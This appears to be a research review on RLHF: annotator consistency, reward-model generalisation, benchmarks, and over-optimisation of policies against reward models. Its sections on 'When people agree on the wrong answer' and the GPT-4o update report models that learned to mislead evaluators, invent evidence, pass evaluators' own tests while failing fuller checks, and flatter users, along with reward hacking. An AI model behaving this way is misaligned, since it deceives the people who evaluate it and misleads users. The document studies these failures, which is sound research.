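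In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), fifty online workers each read pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. On four trials per person, the experimenters then secretly swapped the responses, so that the rejected one appeared as the person's choice. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Some justified the response they had rejected. Others reported no swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they still had at least some memory of it.

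An annotator who misses a swap may still have chosen well, because a person can pick the better of two unfamiliar texts and quickly forget which was which. The experiment does show that annotators rarely notice when their choice is recorded wrongly, and that their explanations afterwards are weak evidence of why they chose as they did. To test whether the choices are stable, researchers would need to show the same people the same pairs again later.

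### Removing the less consistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent PluriHarms annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, but their appendix supports smaller effects.

The 13.2 points are the difference in average score between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, 6.6 points. To count flipped labels, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took the majority view of whether a prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half gave a different label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half for 11. The published 18.6% appears to be both counts added together, since 28 of 150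 is 18.7%.

Some labels would flip under almost any change of panel. Li and colleagues deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline cases, aiming to take 64% of the prompts from the middle of the harm scale. On such prompts, replacing a few people on a panel of five can easily change the majority label.

The filter itself may also remove the wrong people. Its measure of inconsistency compares how much an annotator's scores vary within a harm theme, such as child safety, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts:

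$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of one annotator's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of that annotator's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's scores vary as much within the theme as they do across random prompts. The ratio cannot distinguish unstable judgement from attention to detail, because the prompts in a theme can range from mild to dangerous. An annotator who gives the mild child-safety prompts 10 and the dangerous ones 90 has a high ratio for that theme, while one who reads less carefully and gives them all 90 has a ratio of zero.

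This could also explain why the more "consistent" annotators gave higher harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average score. People who treat a whole topic as dangerous will also give its mild prompts high scores. Ghafouri and colleagues instead take the correlation as evidence that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness and so would not cancel out when averaged. Neither interpretation establishes which group's labels are better. The paper leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

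The same measure provides some evidence that annotators' judgements have structure. The average ratio was well below 1, so most people's scores varied less within a theme than chance would predict.

### How often annotators agree, and why they don't

The best-known agreement rates come from early RLHF projects and are now mainly of historical interest. Stiennon and colleagues reported in 2020 that researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported agreement rates for InstructGPT of 73% among the contractors who produced the training data and 77% among a separate group who did not produce any. Current rates are hard to find. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

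An agreement rate of 73% could come from very different data. If all pairs are equally hard, each labeller picks the more popular response 84% of the time. If every pair is either obvious or a pure guess, 46% are obvious and 54% are guesses. In practice, difficulty varies a lot, and the easier judgements look fairly reliable. On the Goldman Sachs questions, 89% of annotators gave two scores within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements of clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

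Aggregating labels helps with the harder pairs if annotators' errors are independent. If each annotator has a 60% chance of picking the better response, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Most RLHF comparisons have far fewer than 101 labels, but a reward model can average over many similar pairs. When annotators share a bias, aggregation can make errors more likely. If each has only a 40% chance of picking the better response, a majority of 101 picks it just 2% of the time.

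Recent studies find that disagreement depends on both the question and the person. PluriHarms (Li and colleagues) found that features of the prompts explain 27% of the variation in harm scores. Annotators with more experience of online toxicity gave higher scores, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. These traits explain only 2% of the variation, or 7% when combinations of traits are included. Using much the same traits, Ghafouri and colleagues could barely predict which annotators would be inconsistent. Background therefore seems to affect how harmful annotators find a prompt more than how consistently they judge it, and developers cannot use demographics to screen out inconsistent annotators.

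PRISM shows similar disagreements over values. Before the conversations, most participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter in a language model, and the average importance ratings were between 86 and 89 out of 100. Ratings for whether a model should reflect their values averaged 54 and varied widely. These general ratings only weakly predicted how people judged actual responses, which fits Slovic's view that people form many preferences while looking at the options. Kirk and colleagues also found that model rankings depended on who was asked. One version of Llama fell seven places among participants in Asia, and one Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa.

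Some disagreement between annotators comes from the instructions. "Helpful" may mean informative to one and emotionally supportive to another. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them the same question twice would not reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups for this problem, since clearer criteria would resolve it better than personalised models would.

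### When people agree on the wrong answer

Stable, shared judgements can still be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked experienced Python programmers to judge whether programs were correct. Different programmers' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with the truth. A reward model trained on such judgements could learn the programmers' shared errors.

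The main experiments tested whether RLHF exploits these errors. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, both with about 7 billion parameters. Each question had two answers, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too little human data, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

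People then judged outputs from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had produced each one. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question, and ten students had ten minutes per program. They earned a bonus for correct judgements.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
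| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely changed. With the second reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

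Several checks support the result. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each setup, so a few gullible people cannot explain it. Evaluators also spent slightly more time on programs written after RLHF. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

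The task was difficult, though. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read in three minutes, and evaluators were already wrong more than 40% of the time before RLHF. People with more time or better tools might resist the effect. The programming reward also only simulated human judgement, although it matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another. The experiment shows that ordinary RLHF can make errors more convincing, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in current commercial models.

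### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

People may also reward a response for agreeing with them. *Sycophancy* means flattering users or endorsing their views at the expense of the truth. Lambert counts it among the biases that preference data pass on to models, and points out that labelling instructions often don't address it. It is unclear whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since that person has the most to gain from agreement.

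OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

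OpenAI's update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Its first statement said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not have helped, because averaging does not remove a preference for agreeable answers that users share.

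OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. Standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. Their approval was poor evidence against sycophancy, since a sycophantic model is good at winning approval. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user metrics look good.

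How much the thumbs ratings contributed is uncertain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only those ratings. Changes to memory and training data may also have contributed. Still, the episode is evidence that human approval can reward the wrong behaviour in a widely used product, and that other reward signals can limit the effect.

Checking whether annotators are consistent is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items for each annotator, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeated labels add $250 to a $5,000 project. Checking whether annotators are correct costs much more, because it requires a standard other than ordinary approval. Wen and colleagues were able to use full test suites and answers that several people agreed on without a time limit, but they note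 that expert judgements of this quality are usually too expensive to collect for large-scale training.

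## What it means for a reward model to generalise

Even if every label were stable and correct, the reward model would still have to score responses that nobody has compared. People who say that a reward model generalises may mean any of three things.

| Claim | The reward model correctly ranks |
|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | unseen pairs from the source that supplied its training data |
| Transfer | answers to new kinds of prompt, or answers written by other models |
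| Accuracy under selection | responses that someone picked, or that a policy learned to write, because they score highly |

RLHF needs a reward model that is accurate on the responses that optimisation selects, and accuracy on random pairs doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that it wrongly scores a random one in every thousand far above the rest. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the model's accuracy on random pairs is at least 99.8%. But a batch of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and best-of-$n$ sampling then picks an overrated response. Reinforcement learning draws far more samples than that, and it makes the overrated responses it samples more probable.

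### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, and labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so the data determine each prompt's scores only up to an additive constant. A score of 5 on one prompt therefore cannot be compared with a score of 3 on another. This does no harm in RLHF, because the policy only has to choose among responses to the same prompt.

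The more serious gap is on responses unlike any in the training data. Suppose each response has a quality and a length, both between −2 and 2 in the training data, and the reward model learns to score a response as its quality plus half its length. The table compares this model with a second one that gives no extra reward for length above 2.

| Response | Quality | Length | Quality plus half of length | Same, but length counts only up to 2 |
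|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best answer in the range of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A very long, mediocre answer | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The two reward models give identical scores to every response in the data, so no test on pairs from that source can distinguish them. But only a policy trained on the first would write very long, mediocre answers. The first model's length bonus is fairly harmless within the range of the data, where the highest-scoring answer is also the best one.

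A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to its accuracy on the pairs a trained policy produces. If quality and length vary independently and by the same amount, the first reward model ranks 85% of pairs in order of quality. If training makes the policy's answers similar in quality but uneven in length, so that length varies four times as much as quality, and both follow bell curves, the same reward model ranks only 65% of pairs correctly. Accuracy therefore depends on the set of responses as well as on the reward model.

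Developers may not even be able to tell from the data that the reward model uses length. If better answers in the data are always longer in exact proportion, quality and length are equal on this scale. A reward model that puts a weight of 1.5 on quality and none on length would then give each response in the data the same score as a model with those weights swapped. More comparisons from that source would not help. Developers would need pairs in which the better answer is not the longer one, such as a long bad answer against a short good one.

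### What fills the gap

When comparisons don't determine a response's score, the score depends partly on the language model the reward model was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used the models to score large sets of single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. In an earlier test with this question, a Gemma-based model ranked variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one ranked variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

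To isolate the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same data and settings. The difference between the two shrank at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through training. The two became close only with roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. The questions were deliberately value-laden and the answers one word long, so ordinary preference data probably offered little guidance on them. The size of the effect on longer, everyday answers is less clear.

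In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked text from their own base model, or a closely related model, slightly higher than other reward models did.

Length and style are the best-known *shortcuts*, features that correlate with quality in the data but aren't quality themselves. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while response length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model also produced better policies, so scale seems to help with this shortcut. Other shortcuts are harder to anticipate. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, and in one highly rated run 94% of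 the stories opened with the same line.

### What benchmarks test

Reward-model benchmarks mostly measure transfer. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% are unpublished prompts from real users, which reduces the chance that a reward model was trained on them. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good answer above all three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

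In mid-2025, the best reward model scored 84.1% overall on RewardBench 2. It scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, whose scores on the two benchmarks matched more closely than those of other developers' models. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the original benchmark.

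The questions with several right answers test whether a reward model ignores differences that should not matter. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers to "Name a color of the rainbow", so the gap between their scores should be smaller than the gap between either score and that of a wrong answer. The best reward models scored about 90% on these questions, and several otherwise strong ones scored below 70%. Rewording the input tests the same ability. Malik and colleagues cite the reWordBench work on the "surprising brittleness" of reward models, which tests them on altered inputs, including typos.

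By early 2026, strong reward models had become hard to tell apart by accuracy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split the RewardBench 2 questions into pairs, which raises the score from random guessing to 50%, and most of the models it tested scored around 90%. On a benchmark of ordinary human preferences, the same models matched people's choices only 60% to 70% of the time. Disagreement among people probably explains part of that shortfall.

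### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model works in best-of-$n$ sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from the same policy, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. Choosing one of 16 is mild selection, and all 16 come from a policy that has not been trained against the reward model.

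They then used 17 reward models to train a policy called Tulu with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, lowest score | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built on Tulu, middling score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, high score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
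| Built on Llama Instruct, highest score | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking from 16 responses, but PPO training with it barely improved the policy. Without the three weakest reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result across the other 14 is about −0.7. Most of that correlation comes from five reward models built on a different model from the policy or trained on different prompts. Among the rest, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all led to nearly the same PPO result. A benchmark can therefore rule out a very bad reward model, but it does not identify the best one for a given policy. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model.

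Similar findings date back to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which reported that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse RLHF results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models against individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much better with both best-of-$n$ and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

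Raychev and colleagues found the same problem in reward models that read two stories and write a verdict. Those that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, but those that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. One reasoning reward model also trained a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. The two kinds of reward model also differed in training method, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. In addition, the ratings came from another learned judge that answers immediately. When a different judge compared the resulting stories, it preferred those from policies trained with immediate-answer reward models in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

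### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its proxy reward kept rising.

The reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare those reasons with a reference explanation. On one benchmark, the reasons failed this check in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In an example of this failure, someone says their presentation went terribly, and the reward model rightly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained on that judgement could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

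Across seven reward models, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policy, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which counts a verdict as correct only if its reasons also pass, reached 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this contrast depends on RRM-32B. Without it, the published results give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. A useful test should predict collapses like RRM-32B's, which is a good reason to include it, but one collapse is weak evidence for such a large difference. The written reasons may also fail to reflect what determined the verdict.

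### When accuracy is not enough

Accuracy depends on whether a reward model's scores are in the right order, not on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this spacing limits how fast a policy can learn. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the scores across the policy's responses to a prompt. When it is small, sampled responses get nearly the same score, so the reward provides little signal for favouring one over another. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so it is ten times longer when the variance is a thousand times smaller.

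Rescaling all the scores does not always solve this. A reward model might score all the responses the policy is likely to write within 0.01 of each other, and give widely different scores only to responses the policy almost never writes. The same reward model could work well for another policy that often writes those responses.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, using a stronger reward model as the gold reward. They trained some of the several reward models on pairs of the policy's own responses and others on pairs from a public dataset. They made another by compressing the gold reward's scores without changing their order.

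| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on an equal mix | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Gold reward with scores squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them designed to separate accuracy from variance, and they describe early training. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell.

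The third row shows why it matters which responses are used to measure accuracy. That reward model would score highest of the three trained ones on a benchmark made from the dataset, but it ranks the policy's own responses only a little better than chance. Reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, a wrong score from the reward model usually does little harm if it is below the policy's current average, because training moves probability away from that response anyway. A wrong score can even help. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre one. With correct scores, the policy first settles on the mediocre response and can stay there for a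 very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives that response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one.

They also prove that errors on responses the policy is very unlikely to write have almost no effect on training. This is reassuring only for short runs, because the probability below which a response can be ignored shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. In the example with quality and length, an answer of length 10 may be too rare to matter at first. But a policy rewarded for slightly longer answers will write more of them, which makes even longer answers more likely.

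Shang and colleagues used these results to design an accuracy measure that ignores some of the errors unlikely to do harm. They tested it with 13 reward models and four policies. The measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### Training reward models to ignore irrelevant features

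One approach limits how much a reward model can know about each response. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this with an *information bottleneck*. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses a response into a short list of numbers, $s$, with some random noise added, and computes the score from that list alone. For each comparison, training maximises

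$$\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. The second penalises the information that $s$ contains about the response. It is zero if $s$ has the same standard normal distribution for every response, and it grows as $s$ contains more information about the response. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. A feature is worth keeping only if it improves the prediction of people's choices by more than it adds to the weighted penalty.

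The bottleneck should remove features unrelated to the labels, but it cannot identify a shortcut that predicts the labels well. If quality and length always rise together in the data, the bottleneck will keep whichever takes less information to encode, which may well be length.

Miao and colleagues trained four policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare their answers. The table shows how often the policy trained with InfoRM won and lost on prompts testing harmlessness. The remaining comparisons were ties.

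| Policy | Against a standard reward model | Against a standard reward model plus a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | won 64%, lost 8% | won 35%, lost 28% |
| Mistral 7B | won 69%, lost 10% | won 38%, lost 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | won 70%, lost 6% | won 30%, lost 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | won 69%, lost 7% | won 25%, lost 27% |

InfoRM is clearly better than a standard reward model when neither has a KL penalty. A standard reward model with a KL penalty does about as well as InfoRM on harmlessness, and better for Qwen2.5. InfoRM beats the penalised model on helpfulness, winning 62% to 71% of comparisons and losing at most 15%. GPT-4 judged every comparison, so the results would not reveal any shortcut that GPT-4 shares with the reward models.

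Another approach is to train the reward model on its reasons as well as its verdicts. When Lai and colleagues rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40% to 47%. Their method, R-Align, rewards a correct verdict only if another model also approves the reasons. The model trained this way reached 76.3% accuracy, and the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons fell to 29%.

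The benefit carried over to the policy, whose average score across eight benchmarks was 53.9 before RLHF, 59.4 after training with the verdict-only reward model and 61.7 after training with R-Align. The gains came mainly from general conversation, while scores in mathematics and science fell slightly. A stronger language model wrote most of the reference explanations that R-Align depends on, so R-Align may pass on that model's mistakes.

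ODIN, a third method, trains a reward model with two outputs, one of which absorbs the effect of length so that developers can discard it. This works only for a shortcut that someone has already identified.

Restraining the policy can still help when the reward model is better. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a penalty based on the policy's internal activations to training with each of InfoRM and ODIN. On harmlessness prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the policy trained with InfoRM and the penalty won 60% of comparisons against the one trained with InfoRM alone and lost 15%. In the same comparison for ODIN, the policy trained with the penalty won 52% and lost 18%.

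## What happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model

Training against an imperfect reward model usually improves the policy at first and later makes it worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this rise and fall systematically, and many later experiments reuse its design.

### A reward model in place of labellers

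Measuring the decline with people is expensive because each stage of training needs a fresh set of judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

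"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used both best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO, and left out the KL penalty except when testing its effect. It measured the policy's distance from the reference policy as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. For best-of-$n$, it calculated the KL divergence as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.0.

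With both methods, proxy reward kept rising, while gold reward rose at first and then fell. A simple formula for each method fits the gold reward well, with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the method and the reward model.

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | $d\,(a-b\,d)$ | $d\,(a-b\log d)$ |
| Position of the peak | $d=a/2b$ | $d=e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Height of the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
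| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula has infinite slope at $d=0$, so it probably fails at the very start of training.

One riddle from the experiment illustrates the averages. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 1,000, it was a sentence about a tornado. The tornado response had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48).

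### Why gold reward rises and then falls

The early rise is roughly proportional to $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the highest average reward any policy can reach at a given divergence. If the scores of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest possible gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Doubling this maximum therefore requires four times the divergence.

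This formula describes the reward being optimised. To see what happens to the gold reward, suppose that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves with an average of zero. The expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward $r$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r^*\mid r]=r\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the error varies as much as the gold reward, we should expect a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy to be only 1 point better in gold reward. The other point is error, which selecting for high scores also favours. But gold reward still rises with proxy reward, so this kind of error cannot explain the fall in gold reward.

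Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a different kind of error, which appears once the policy's responses no longer resemble the reward model's training data, as with the length bonus in the previous section. They associate $a$ with the first kind of error and $b$ with the second, but did not test the two separately. The theorems on heavy-tailed error in the next section show that independent errors can also cause a fall if extreme errors are common enough.

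### What moves the peak

In reinforcement learning, one value of $a$ fitted all the proxy reward models, while $b$ decreased smoothly as the models grew. With a larger proxy, the policy could therefore move further from the reference before gold reward began to fall, and gold reward peaked higher.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it.

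Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that size mattered less than they expected. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

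PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy reward, and to over-optimise. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found the same pattern on summarisation and safety tasks. Best-of-$n$ came close to the theoretical limit at every divergence, while PPO and two other training methods stayed well below it. At the highest divergences, this took almost 10,000 samples per prompt, so best-of-$n$ is not a practical replacement for training. A KL budget that suits one method can be far too large or too small for another.

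The fitted curve also gives an estimate of what fresh comparisons are worth. Suppose developers split a run of total length $d$ into $k$ equal stages and retrain the reward model before each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the gain becomes

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k$$

The extra gold reward is $b\,d\log k$, so going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

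### The KL penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained a policy with several strengths of KL penalty, using a reward model of the same size as the policy. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference, but at any given KL divergence the gold reward was the same with the penalty as without it. They describe the penalty's effect as similar to training without a penalty and stopping early.

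The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, as the penalised objective is designed to do. But the gold reward did not measurably increase, so the gap between the two widened.

A penalty that only stops training early can still be useful, because developers have no gold reward to monitor and the penalty keeps a run from continuing far past the point where gold reward peaks. Choosing $\beta$ is then about as hard as choosing when to stop. But the finding is evidence against the idea that the penalty steers the policy towards better changes for the same amount of divergence.

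Gao and colleagues caution that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used default settings for PPO. Even without a KL penalty, PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, and they could not say why. Lambert contradicts their result, writing that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence.

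In more recent experiments with a KL penalty, gold reward levels off instead of falling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies with a $\beta$ of 0.005 and averaged two 8-billion-parameter reward models to get the gold reward. They measured the share of the gain in proxy reward that had no matching gain in gold reward:

| Policy | Qwen reward model | Llama reward model |
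|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 41% | 43% |
| Llama | 61% | 66% |

In one run with the Qwen policy and reward model, this share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600. Gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so almost all of the later increase in the reward model's score came without an increase in gold reward.

Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing a fall in gold reward, but their evidence is weak. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, gold reward dropped by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. But the drop ranged from zero to 0.10 in their main runs, which all used the same penalty. Early stopping would also produce the plateau, because a policy that settles near the peak never reaches the decline.

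### The same curve without a reward model

*Direct alignment* methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The policy that maximises the penalised objective satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. DPO therefore puts $\beta$ times the log ratio into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the score. The policy acts as its own reward model, and a single round of ordinary supervised training replaces the last two stages of RLHF.

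Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$ for each, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a small $\beta$, most policies performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

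Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-$n$ formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall is well supported, but the results do not show which formula is right.

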